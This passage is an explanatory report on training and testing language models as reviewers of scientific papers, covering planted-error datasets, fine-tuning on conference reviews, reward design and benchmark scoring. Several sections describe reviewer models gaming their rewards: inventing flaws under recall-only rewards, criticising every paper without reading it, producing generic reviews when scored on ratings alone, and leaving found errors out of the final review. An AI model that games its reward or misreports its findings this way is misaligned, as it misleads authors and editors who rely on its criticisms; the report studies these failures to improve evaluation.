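A developer can plant an error in a good paper and record the change. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, started with 500 papers on language processing. For each paper, experts chose suitable flaws from 11 types, such as a missing baseline or an unsuitable dataset. GPT-4o then rewrote the relevant passages and wrote a short description of the flaw. Human validators kept 1,000 examples, 112 of them after revision. Xu and colleagues built these as a test, but the same procedure can produce training data, with the altered paper as the input and the description as the target. *FLAWS* (2025) plants errors that target each paper's main claims.

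The training set should include deleted information as well as false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Seven of the errors went undetected by every AI system, and all seven were omissions. The flaw in the supplement trial is also an omission, and a reader can notice the missing comparison only by knowing that it should be there.

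The training set should also include the sound originals, with a target such as "no serious flaw found". If every training paper has a flaw, the model can lower its loss by criticising everything. Each original shares a topic, journal and writing style with its altered copy, so the model has to use the flaw to tell them apart, unless the editing leaves other traces. If a language model has rewritten only the flawed copies, its phrasing may give them away, so it should make harmless edits to the originals as well. This advice rests on reasoning, because none of the studies discussed here trained one model with sound copies and another without them.

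Even with good pairs, a model may learn a skill that doesn't carry over to natural errors. If an editor changes a mean from 3.45 to 3.47 in the results but not in the table, the model can find the error by looking for mismatches. The supplement researchers never ran the comparison they needed, so their paper contains no such mismatch. The FLAWS procedure reduces this problem by letting the model that plants an error edit several passages to keep the paper consistent.

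Experimental evidence on this point comes from much simpler tasks. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to multiplication problems and sudoku puzzles. One in five solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a step that recognised the error and a step that corrected it. The models learned to write those two steps, but the training did not make them correct their own mistakes. More elaborate methods of placing the errors didn't help either. Larger models that criticise other people's papers may do better, but until someone shows that they do, developers should test them on natural errors kept out of training, such as those in withdrawn preprints.

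### Fine-tuning on conference reviews

Two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, publish many of their reviews on the website OpenReview. This gives developers tens of thousands of papers with written criticisms.

Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) created *OpenReviewer* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 79,000 of these reviews, selected for their reviewers' confidence in their judgement. The model receives the text of a paper and a blank review form, which it fills in. Its overall rating matched at least one human reviewer's on 55.5% of 400 unseen papers, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also too generous, with an average rating of 7.7 out of 10, while OpenReviewer and the human reviewers both averaged 5.4.

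We can learn little about the criticisms from that match. OpenReviewer's ratings differed from the human reviewers' average by a mean of 0.96 points. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, a program that gave every paper 5.4 would be off by about the same amount. Idahl and Ahmadi also had GPT-4o choose which of two reviews was closer to the human ones, and it chose OpenReviewer's over its own in 60% of cases. They acknowledge that this test assumes a review is better if it is more like the human ones, which may not be true.

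*CycleResearcher* (2024) describes CycleReviewer, a model trained on a dataset called Review-5k. CycleReviewer reads a whole paper and writes reviews from several simulated reviewers, starting with the harshest, followed by a senior reviewer's summary and recommendation. The project also used CycleReviewer's scores as a reward for training a second model to write papers, so any weakness in the reviewer could affect those papers too.

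In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model the reasoning behind a review. They had other models write the intermediate steps for 13,378 ICLR submissions, using the submissions and their reviews. These steps compare the paper with earlier work, combine the reviewers' points with the authors' replies, and look for evidence in the paper for each criticism. They then fine-tuned Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to produce the steps and the final review. On ICLR 2024 papers, its ratings had a mean squared error of 1.31, compared with 2.49 for the 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer.

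DeepReviewer's accept-or-reject predictions were right for 68.8% of the ICLR 2025 test papers, but the conference rejected 68.9% of them, so always predicting rejection would have done as well. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, used as a judge, rated DeepReviewer's reviews above those of OpenAI's o1 in 88% of comparisons, but it had also written part of the training data, which may have biased it towards DeepReviewer's style. In January 2026, *ScholarPeer* reported that its system, which only prompts existing models, won 90.5% of overall comparisons with DeepReviewer-14B, also judged by a model.

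Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested whether such models find errors. They planted 357 errors in recent preprints, 177 in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning. OpenReviewer found two of the astrophysics errors and three of those in machine learning, its own field. A second small fine-tuned reviewer, the PaperAudit-Bench detector, found four and five, respectively. GPT-5.5, asked in one sentence to write a referee report, found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and 63.9% of the machine learning errors. The two small reviewers also had the highest false-positive rates on copies of the papers without planted errors.

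OpenReviewer received only the first 15 pages of each paper, but this can't explain much of its poor performance, because half the astrophysics papers had 13 pages or fewer and half the machine-learning papers had nine or fewer. A more serious limitation is that the test covered errors in mathematics, numbers, citations and internal consistency, but not missing controls or inadequate experiments, which conference reviewers often discuss. Zubeldia and colleagues also didn't test Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. Training on reviews didn't make this small model good at finding errors, but a stronger model might learn more from them.

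Part of the problem may be that many criticisms in reviews are wrong or minor. Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions, 62% written by human reviewers and the rest by GPT-5.2. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each criticism was correct, meaning that it relied on true premises, and whether it was serious enough to threaten a main claim. GPT-5.4 judged 27% to be both correct and serious, 28% correct but minor, and 45% incorrect. A model fine-tuned on unfiltered reviews learns to imitate all three groups, and it learns to sound like a reviewer more easily than it learns to make correct criticisms. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that fine-tuning mainly teaches conventions of style and structure.

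### Fine-tuning on risk-of-bias judgements

Systematic reviews contain more uniform labels, because their authors rate each trial on the same few domains and often give a supporting quotation. In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported on TRoB-1, a model trained on 4,321 such judgements from 199 systematic reviews of lung disease, diabetes and high blood pressure. The judgements covered 1,753 trials and were made with RoB 1, the older Cochrane tool.

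Li and colleagues started with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which saves computing power. The model takes a domain, such as allocation concealment, and a passage from the trial report. It returns a rating of low, unclear or high risk with an exact quotation from the passage. The first stage of training taught the model to make the rating, and the second taught it to keep to the output format.

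Li and colleagues tested TRoB-1 on 161 judgements from 24 trials published in 2025. Two clinicians separately chose the passages, and TRoB-1 was right on 73.9% of judgements with one clinician's choices and 73.3% with the other's. The base model scored 60.2% and 52.2%. Some of the base model's failures were invalid output, but TRoB-1 still scored higher with those excluded. After checking TRoB-1's answers, the clinicians reached 82.0% and 84.5% accuracy without changing any right answer to a wrong one.

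As with the CONSORT results, accuracy overstates how well the model performs. Reviewers had rated 110 of the 161 judgements as low risk, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 68.3%. TRoB-1 found 15 of the 27 high-risk judgements with the first clinician's passages and 16 with the second's. Its F1 scores for high risk imply 8 and 13 false alarms respectively. This is better than always answering "low", which would find no high-risk judgements, but the model still missed about four in ten of them.

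TRoB-1 also relies on a person to find the relevant passages, which is the hardest part of locating a flaw and took the first clinician 330 of the 455 minutes. The model writes a short explanation only after choosing a rating, and its training data contained no explanations. Li and colleagues left out selective reporting because assessing it requires protocols and registry entries, so TRoB-1 couldn't have caught the supplement researchers' switch from week 12 to week 6. They argue that fine-tuning overcomes the limits of prompting, but they compared TRoB-1 only with its base model, so their experiment doesn't show how a frontier model would have done on the same 161 judgements.

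### Rewarding correct criticisms

Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example criticisms, including their mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own criticisms, so what it learns depends on how the developer scores them.

Suppose a paper has one real flaw. Reviewer A raises ten points, one of which is correct. Reviewer B raises only the correct point, and reviewer C raises none.

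| Reviewer | Recall | 1 per real flaw, minus 0.2 per false flag | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten points, one right | 1 | 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8 | 0.18 |
| B: one point, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: no points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on recall alone gives A and B the same score, so training would never discourage the nine invented flaws. With the penalty, A scores below C, who found nothing. F1 also puts B far ahead of A, but still ranks A above C.

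The size of the penalty determines how sure the model should be before it raises a point. If a correct point scores 1 and a false one loses c, raising a point that has probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 0.2, the model gains on average by raising any point with more than a one in six chance of being right. With c = 1, the chance must be better than even. An editor who has time to check many suggestions may prefer the low penalty, while a system that posts criticisms publicly needs a much higher one.

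Sound papers matter here as well. Suppose a model writes in every review that the researchers never compared the groups. It scores 1 on the altered copy of a trial and loses 0.2 on the sound original, so it gets 0.8 per pair without reading either paper. A model that reads both and makes the claim only when it is true scores 1, just 0.2 more. With a penalty of 1, the first model would score 0. Without the sound copy, the two models would score the same at any penalty. F1 needs an extra rule for sound papers, because recall is undefined when there are no flaws to find. The developer could, for example, give a score of 1 for raising no points and 0 otherwise.

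Some rewards push the model towards inventing flaws. *ProReviewer* (2026) trains a reviewer that gathers evidence from a paper step by step. Its reward sensibly penalises the model for citing evidence it never collected and for finishing before it has read every main section. But the reward for completeness requires at least one weakness, so the model loses part of its reward if it reports none in a sound paper.

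### What the trained reviewers learned from their rewards

The first reviewers trained this way received one score for the whole review. In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on part of the DeepReview data and then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 18,000 conference papers. One part of the reward was highest when the model's rating equalled the human reviewers' average and fell along a bell curve as the two moved apart. When this was the only measure of quality, the reviews became generic. That makes sense, because a model can give the supplement trial the expected 3 out of 10 without naming any of its flaws.

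Zeng and colleagues therefore added a model judge, which scored a new review 1 if it judged it better than a reference review and 0 otherwise. They report better ratings than earlier systems, and better reviews as judged by another model. The survey describes REMOR, which instead combines separate scores for qualities such as criticism, relevance and practical suggestions. None of these scores directly measures whether the model found a known flaw.

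Ryu and colleagues trained a model, PaperCritic, to read a paper and write a list of criticisms. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on criticisms that were both correct and serious. In the second stage, the model wrote its own lists, and two other models scored them. One checked whether each criticism was correct. The other checked whether each was serious and which of the known good criticisms the list covered. The reward was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of criticisms that passed both checks) and recall (the share of known good criticisms that the list covered).

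On 100 test papers, PaperCritic had an F1 of 45.1 out of 100. The same base model reached at most 23.7 when trained with any of four rival methods, one of which used a preference reward like that of Zeng and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1. It covered more of the known criticisms than PaperCritic (74% against 51%), but a smaller share of its points passed both checks (29% against 47%).

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On papers from *Nature* and related journals, which were not in the training data, F1 rose from 22.7 to 26.8 with fine-tuning and then to 58.7 with reinforcement learning. On reviews of computer code, fine-tuning lowered F1 from 7.2 to 1.5, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 10.5. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model something specific to ICLR papers. Noisy reviews can't explain the drop, because the fine-tuning used only good criticisms.

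Ryu and colleagues then trained versions with parts of the reward missing or changed:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No reward for recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check for correctness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check for seriousness | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Points count as right only if they match a known criticism | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

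The version with no check for correctness behaved like reviewer A, and about seven in eight of its points failed. The version with no reward for recall made fewer mistakes but missed nine in ten of the known criticisms. These results are the best experimental evidence for the worked case, although Ryu and colleagues used F1 and didn't test a fixed penalty.

The last row matters when training on planted errors because a paper with one planted flaw may also have natural ones, and a reward that counts only the planted flaw as correct penalizes the model for finding the others. The same could happen with original papers that are assumed to be sound but have flaws. A developer can reduce the problem by having experts check a sample of the criticisms that the reward counts as false.

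### When another model gives the reward

Training needs far more judgements than experts can make, so a model makes them instead, and the quality of its judgements limits what the reviewer can learn. Ryu and colleagues measured this effect by replacing their correctness checker, a small model trained on GPT-5.4's judgements, with the same model without that training. PaperCritic's precision fell by 27 points and its recall by 18.

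GPT-5.4 labelled the training criticisms, was used to train the correctness checker and graded the final test, so PaperCritic may have learned GPT-5.4's preferences along with the task. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the test instead, PaperCritic stayed ahead and its F1 hardly changed, at 44.4. The other models' results changed more. Claude Opus 5's recall fell from 74% to 54%, so the two graders must differ in when they count two criticisms as making the same point. Gemini's grading still relied on the list of good criticisms that GPT-5.4 had selected.

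Human checks give some support. On 226 criticisms, GPT-5.4's labels correlated with those of three experts at 0.62, about as well as the experts' labels correlated with one another (0.60). Neither correlation is high, so the reward will include many judgements that a competent reader would dispute. Seven experts also each compared two anonymous reviews of one paper, one by PaperCritic and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest frontier model in the main test. Five preferred PaperCritic's review, but seven papers are too few to establish that it is the better reviewer.

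More specific instructions may make a judge more reliable. A general rubric might reward any review that asks for "additional experiments", and *ActReview* points out that such a rubric doesn't distinguish a paper that needs a robustness test from one that needs a different baseline. *ActReview* therefore uses a separate rubric for each weakness in each paper, written before training began. For the supplement trial, such a rubric would credit a review for noticing that the researchers had not compared the two groups, but not for requesting more participants.

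Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, try to avoid using a model as a judge, because its scores vary with the choice of model and prompt. Their reward measures how similar a review is in meaning to an expert's, and checks every citation against a log of the papers the reviewing model retrieved. The citation check is a good defence against invented references. But the similarity score also comes from a model, and it rewards agreement with conference reviews, whose criticisms are often wrong or minor.

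A developer doesn't need a judge for flaws that a program can check. For example, the GRIM check can test a claim that a mean is impossible, and the reward can depend on the result. The program should take the mean and the sample size from the paper, since a model that supplied its own sample size could make almost any mean look impossible.

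## Testing whether the model finds known errors

A program can detect an impossible mean, but for most flaws a developer needs a set of papers with known errors and a way to compare the model's criticisms with those errors. In tests from 2025, leading models mostly found about 20% to 50% of the errors. In tests from 2026, the best models found about 55% to 80%, and one specialised system found 90% of a small set. These figures are only a rough measure of progress, because the tests differ in how hard the errors are to find and how strictly the scorers count a match.

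### Scoring a list of criticisms

The answer key lists every known error in the test papers. A criticism that matches an error in the key is a true positive (TP), and one that matches nothing is a false positive (FP). An error that the model misses is a false negative (FN). Then

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Many tests limit the model to its k most important criticisms of each paper. Recall within k guesses is the share of known errors that match at least one of those k criticisms.

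Suppose a test has four papers and five known errors. The supplement trial has two, the impossible mean and the missing comparison, and each of the other papers has one. The model lists five criticisms of each paper in order of importance. For the supplement trial, it ranks the missing comparison first and the impossible mean fourth. It ranks the second paper's error second and the third paper's error fifth, and misses the error in the fourth paper.

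| Criticisms counted per paper (k) | Errors found | Recall within k | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 2/12 = 17% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 4/20 = 20% |

A developer could truthfully report a recall of 20% or 80% for this model depending on k, so a recall figure means little without it. The measured precision is probably too low because the key contains only known errors. If an expert found that six of the 16 unmatched criticisms were right, the true precision would be 10/20, or 50%.

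### Natural errors

Errors that researchers really made are the most realistic test material. But a test can use an error only if somebody has found it and published a precise description of it, and few errors qualify.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) show how few reported errors are suitable for a benchmark. They used GPT-4o to select 27,233 comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper, drawn from WithdrarXiv's withdrawal comments and PubPeer. They then dropped comments that a reader couldn't check from the paper alone and papers from before 2024, which left 273. Finally, they kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted and that human annotators confirmed were still visible in an archived copy. The resulting benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors in 83 papers.

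Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated figures. Only six concern statistics or experimental set-up, so a model's score on SPOT is little evidence of whether it would catch the flaws in the supplement trial.

Each model received the text and images of a paper and had to list every error with its location. A criticism counted only if the location matched the key and GPT-4.1 confirmed that it described the same error. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, which means it made more than 300 criticisms and found about 19 of the 91 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 10.1%, and no other model exceeded 6%.

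Son and colleagues also ran each model eight times and calculated the share of errors it would find at least once in four runs. For o3 this was 37.8%, compared with 18.4% for a single run. (By the printed formulas, the single-run figure should equal the recall of 21.1%; it is unclear why it doesn't.) If o3 had the same 18.4% chance of finding every error in each run, four runs would find about 56%. The errors must therefore differ a lot in difficulty, which the results by type confirm. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

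The low precision seems to come mostly from mistaken criticisms rather than from an incomplete answer key. Experts in mathematics and materials science checked the criticisms of several withdrawn papers and found only one real error missing from the key, a surface area printed in square centimetres instead of square metres. In one mathematics paper, a gap in the core argument invalidated most of the results, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both criticised only the one section that the gap didn't affect.

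Those scores are now dated. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reran part of SPOT in June 2026, using 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, while the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 89.7%. PAT splits a paper into thematic segments, gives the difficult ones more computing time, has separate agents check each segment, and merges their reports.

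Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with SPOT's original 21.1%, which makes the improvement look bigger than it is. The 21.1% covers all kinds of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 never found. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, although one of the team checked every grade. The comparison between PAT and a single call is more informative, because both used the same papers and grader. But the case study doesn't report precision, so an editor can't tell how many wrong criticisms came with the right ones.

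PAT's design is partly a response to that problem. If a model raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, ten runs produce about 100 issues and include the critical one once on average. The chance that at least one run finds it is still only 65%.

A larger set of natural errors comes from Zhang and Abernethy's *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. They tested models on 245 of the 1,225 withdrawn arXiv papers in their dataset, about half of them in mathematics, and allowed up to five criticisms per paper. A criticism counted as correct only if two model judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that it matched the author's withdrawal comment. The best model, o3, found the error in 48.2% of papers when it received PDFs and 50.6% when it received the LaTeX source code used to typeset them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 11.0% to 24.1%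 with the same change, mainly because it had reported no problem in 65% of the PDFs. A low score can therefore reflect how software reads a file as much as how well the model reasons.

The judges also assessed whether each criticism was correct, even if it didn't match the comment. By this measure, o3's precision was 29.5%, far above its 6.1% on SPOT. The papers and rules differ, but much of the gap probably comes from giving credit for correct criticisms missing from the answer key. The estimate depends on the judges, though, and o3 judged its own criticisms.

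### Planted errors

Developers can plant as many errors as they like and know exactly where each one is. They also control how hard the errors are to find, which affects the scores more than one might expect.

Xu and colleagues built LimitGen, a benchmark of planted flaws in language-processing papers. They told the model which aspect of each paper to examine, such as experimental design, and asked it to list the three most important limitations. GPT-4o named the right type of flaw in 52.0% of cases, compared with 86% for people. Adding a search for related papers raised GPT-4o's score to 64.2%, and a system of several cooperating agents with the same search reached 77.9%.

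Naming the type of flaw is fairly easy, and a model that answers "limited datasets" gets credit even if its reason is wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each correct answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and detail, with misses scored as 0. GPT-4o averaged 1.34 overall, or about 2.6 for the flaws it found, so its descriptions were often vague. All the models tested date from 2024, and their scores shouldn't be used to describe current ones.

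Xi, Rao and colleagues built *FLAWS* in November 2025 from machine-learning papers accepted by a leading conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each planted errors and discarded those that looked too easy. Each model then searched the altered papers for its own errors, and the team removed any that it found. This left 713 paper-error pairs.

The models under test could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance:

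| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's lead at k = 10 comes partly from using its full allowance. It typically returned nine passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro only four.

The last filter makes these scores hard to interpret. Of the 1,358 errors GPT-5 had planted that reached this stage, it found 726 (53%), and the team discarded all of those. Its 30.9% score on the GPT-5 errors left in the benchmark therefore covers only errors it had already missed once. It found 44.0% of the errors planted by Gemini. The filter helps developers rank models because it leaves room for improvement, but GPT-5's score of 39.1% doesn't estimate the share of planted errors it would find in general.

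In *SciReview* (2026), experts planted errors in research texts written by other experts. They aimed for errors that were plausible in context and had serious consequences, and excluded any that a reader could catch by looking up a fact. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. When a single false positive failed a run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. The choice of model therefore depends on how much harm a false criticism would do. An author checking a draft might prefer GPT-5.4, while a journal that sends criticisms straight to authors would do better with Gemini.

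Three more tests from 2026 used newer models or a wider range of fields. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a program that checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. With OpenAIReview, it did best on flawed experimental design and analysis (85.2%) and worst on small changes to formulas and numbers (47.3%).

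Nguyen and colleagues also checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged that 33 were real errors, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. A perfect reviewer who flagged only real errors would therefore score between 83% and 95%, so 71.6% is closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

Zubeldia and colleagues grade each error in their test as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle citation error, for example, slightly misquotes a value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion. Detection rates generally rose with severity, but the strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to find. Skepthical, the team's own system, found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical did better because it has to retrieve and read the cited papers, whereas a version of Claude with the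 same access to those papers never opened one.

Litvak's test on psychology papers is the closest to the supplement trial. The models found nearly all of the first set of planted errors, so Litvak had to delete information as well as insert mistakes to make the test hard enough. GPT-5.5 then found 71 of 100 errors, but it made 512 comments, about seven for each error found. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

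| Test (2026) | Errors | Best single model | Best reviewing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 natural, in proofs and equations | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% | PAT, 90% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | GPT-5.5, 60% | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | GPT-5.5, 69% | Skepthical, 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | GPT-5.5, 81% | Skepthical, 77% |
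| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5, 71% | Refine.ink, 57% |
| *SciReview* | Planted by experts | GPT-5.4, 62% | None tested |

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the figures are probably slightly out of date. Combining different models also helps. All the systems in Litvak's test together found 93 errors, and the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview together found 83.3%. Running the same model repeatedly found extra errors on SPOT, but three runs found no more than one run did in Litvak's test.

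None of these recall figures applies directly to real papers, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is. For example, a model that finds 90% of wrong numbers and 20% of missing comparisons would have a recall of 55% on a test with as many of one as of the other. If real papers contain four missing comparisons for every wrong number, its recall on them would be (0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 5, or 34%. Litvak spread the errors evenly over categories and calls this the test's most important limitation.

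Errors written by a language model may also be easy for other language models to notice. Nguyen and colleagues, who used Gemini 3 Flash to write their errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to select them, warn that their set may be biased in this way. The editing can leave traces too. If the reviewer often flags harmless edits by the model that wrote the errors, it is reacting to the rewriting as well as the errors.

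### What the prompt gives away

Most of these tests told the model to look for errors. *Beyond Imitation* points out that the tests on withdrawn papers did this too, so they show what a model can find when told to look, but not what it would include in an ordinary review.

*ProReviewer* tested several reviewing systems on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error, and counted an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system found 27% of the errors. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the review.

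Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same models the same papers with a short prompt and a long one. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 11.1% of those in machine learning papers when the prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, it found 37.3% and 51.1%. The long prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate by 17 percentage points in machine learning but hardly at all in astrophysics. Because someone who asks whether a supplement improves memory will not attach such instructions, a test prompt should resemble the one that users will write.

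A prompt can go further and name the flaw. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a 2021 paper on recognising human gestures in drone video. The researchers had filmed six people, used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and reported about 99% accuracy. They had apparently split the data frame by frame, so frames of the same person appeared in both sets. This overlap, called data leakage, means the accuracy doesn't show how well the system would recognise a stranger's gestures.

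All six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, identified the data leakage. They pointed to the almost perfect results and to training and test curves that rose together. But Varga had asked them to examine the evaluation method and those same charts, and to determine whether the results were free from data leakage. A model that answered "leakage" about every paper would also have passed. The case shows that current models can explain this flaw from the published text, but showing that they can detect it would also require papers in which the researchers had kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set, not both.

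### When a criticism matches the key

A test with 245 papers and five criticisms per paper requires over a thousand comparisons with the key for every model, so testers usually use a model judge rather than people. The judge receives the description of the known error and one criticism, and answers whether they refer to the same problem.

It is hard to decide whether a model's criticism is the same as the one in the key. Suppose the key for the supplement trial is "the researchers never compared the change in the two groups". A criticism that they tested each group only against its own baseline clearly matches. A generous judge might also accept "The statistical analysis is inadequate", which is true but would fit thousands of papers, or "With 20 people per group, the trial is too small", which also concerns the comparison of the groups but is about a different problem.

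The share of errors a model is credited with finding can depend heavily on which model judges its criticisms. Zhang and Abernethy scored the same o3-written criticisms separately with each of their judges. o3 was credited with finding the error in 80.4% of the papers when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but in 50.2% when o3 was. In one case, the author's comment mentioned an error in equation 13, and the criticism concerned a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. Gemini's response called it "extremely likely" that they were the same equation. Telling Gemini to answer no unless it was certain made little difference.

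If a model's true recall is r, and the judge gives credit for a share f of the errors it missed, its measured recall is

r + (1 − r) × f

If o3's stricter verdicts were right, Gemini gave credit for about 61% of the misses. Longer lists of criticisms make such false credit more likely. A judge that accepts one wrong criticism in ten will accept at least one of five wrong criticisms 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A model can therefore raise its measured recall by writing more criticisms, without finding more errors.

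A lenient judge distorts scores more than rankings. Both judges ranked o3 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last by a wide margin. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can use a lenient judge, provided both models write about the same number of criticisms.

Strict rules can also undercount the errors a model finds. Son and colleagues required the right location, so a model that described an error correctly but attributed it to the wrong equation got no credit. Xi and colleagues were more lenient and counted an error as found if either the wording of the returned passage overlapped enough with the altered text or a model judge accepted it. Overlapping text shows that the model found the place, but not that it understood what was wrong there. Nguyen and colleagues required the criticism to quote the altered passage and a judge to score its explanation at least 3 out of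 5.

Using several judges is safer than using one, particularly if they come from different companies. Zubeldia and colleagues took the majority verdict of three judges, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. But the judges may agree because they are lenient in the same way, and a human checked the verdicts for only one paper. Xi and colleagues compared their scoring with 253 verdicts on which two human annotators agreed. Their scoring gave credit for six of the 190 errors that the annotators said the model had missed, and gave no credit for one of the 63 that they said it had found.

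Reviews of clean papers let a developer check a judge with less work. The developer has the model review the paper before anyone plants the error, then gives that review and the answer key to the judge. The error wasn't there yet, so every match the judge reports is a mistake.

### Whether the model already knows the answer

Contamination means that the test papers, or discussions of their errors, were in the model's training data. A model trained on a withdrawal notice could name the error without finding it in the paper. The papers in Zhang and Abernethy's test date from 2007 to 2024, and arXiv displays their withdrawal comments publicly. Zhang and Abernethy argue that models rarely memorise individual documents from a huge corpus. That is reasonable for exact wording, but a model would need only a loose association between a title and a faulty lemma to name the error. The gesture-recognition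 paper had also attracted published criticism before Varga used it.

The usual protection is to use papers that appeared after the model's training data ended. Zubeldia and colleagues used arXiv submissions from two days in April and July 2026, after the cutoff date of every model they used. The papers in *FLAWS* first appeared after January 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a cutoff of March 2025. Cutoff dates are also not entirely dependable, because companies don't guarantee that they used no newer text in later stages of training.

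This protection works better for planted errors than for natural ones. A developer can plant an error in a paper on the day it appears, but months or years may pass before anyone notices a natural error and the author admits it. By then, newer models may have trained on both the paper and the admission. SPOT's papers were recent when the benchmark came out in May 2025, but its errors have been public since then, so a high score from a 2026 model is harder to trust.

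A developer can use altered copies of papers to test whether a model is relying on what it learned about them in training. For a natural error, the developer corrects only the error. If the model still reports it, the model is probably repeating something from its training data. With a planted error, the model may find it only because it trained on the original paper and the altered number doesn't match. To check for this, the developer can plant the same kinds of error in papers from before and after the model's training cutoff and compare the share it finds. A clearly lower share on the later papers would suggest that training on the originals helped.

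Familiarity with a field can help a model find errors even without contamination. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers and 58% of those in machine-learning papers, although all the papers were new. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine-learning literature better, and that more of the errors there involved well-known methods credited to the wrong paper.

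Testers also have to control web access. Zhang and Abernethy turned off search because a model might have found the withdrawal comments online. PAT uses Google Search in its final step to check for invented references. The case study on SPOT mentions no safeguard to keep that search from turning up a withdrawal notice.

Publishing a test makes contamination more likely. Litvak released all the papers and errors anyway, reasoning that others can easily repeat the procedure with ten new papers. For a developer who plans to test several generations of a model, the procedure is more useful than the papers. A private set, replaced for each new model, avoids most of these problems.

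## Comparing models with human reviewers, on flawed and on sound papers

A test with planted errors measures how many flaws a model finds, but an appraiser must also avoid faulting sound papers. Three studies of current models from October 2026 measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In one, all 15 models found more errors in clinical trials than human reviewers had. In another, four models often missed planted flaws, yet mostly recommended major revision or rejection for articles that leading journals had already published. In the third, judges preferred a model's reviews to those of paid experts. None of the studies had people and models review the same mixture of flawed and sound papers.

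### Errors planted in trial reports

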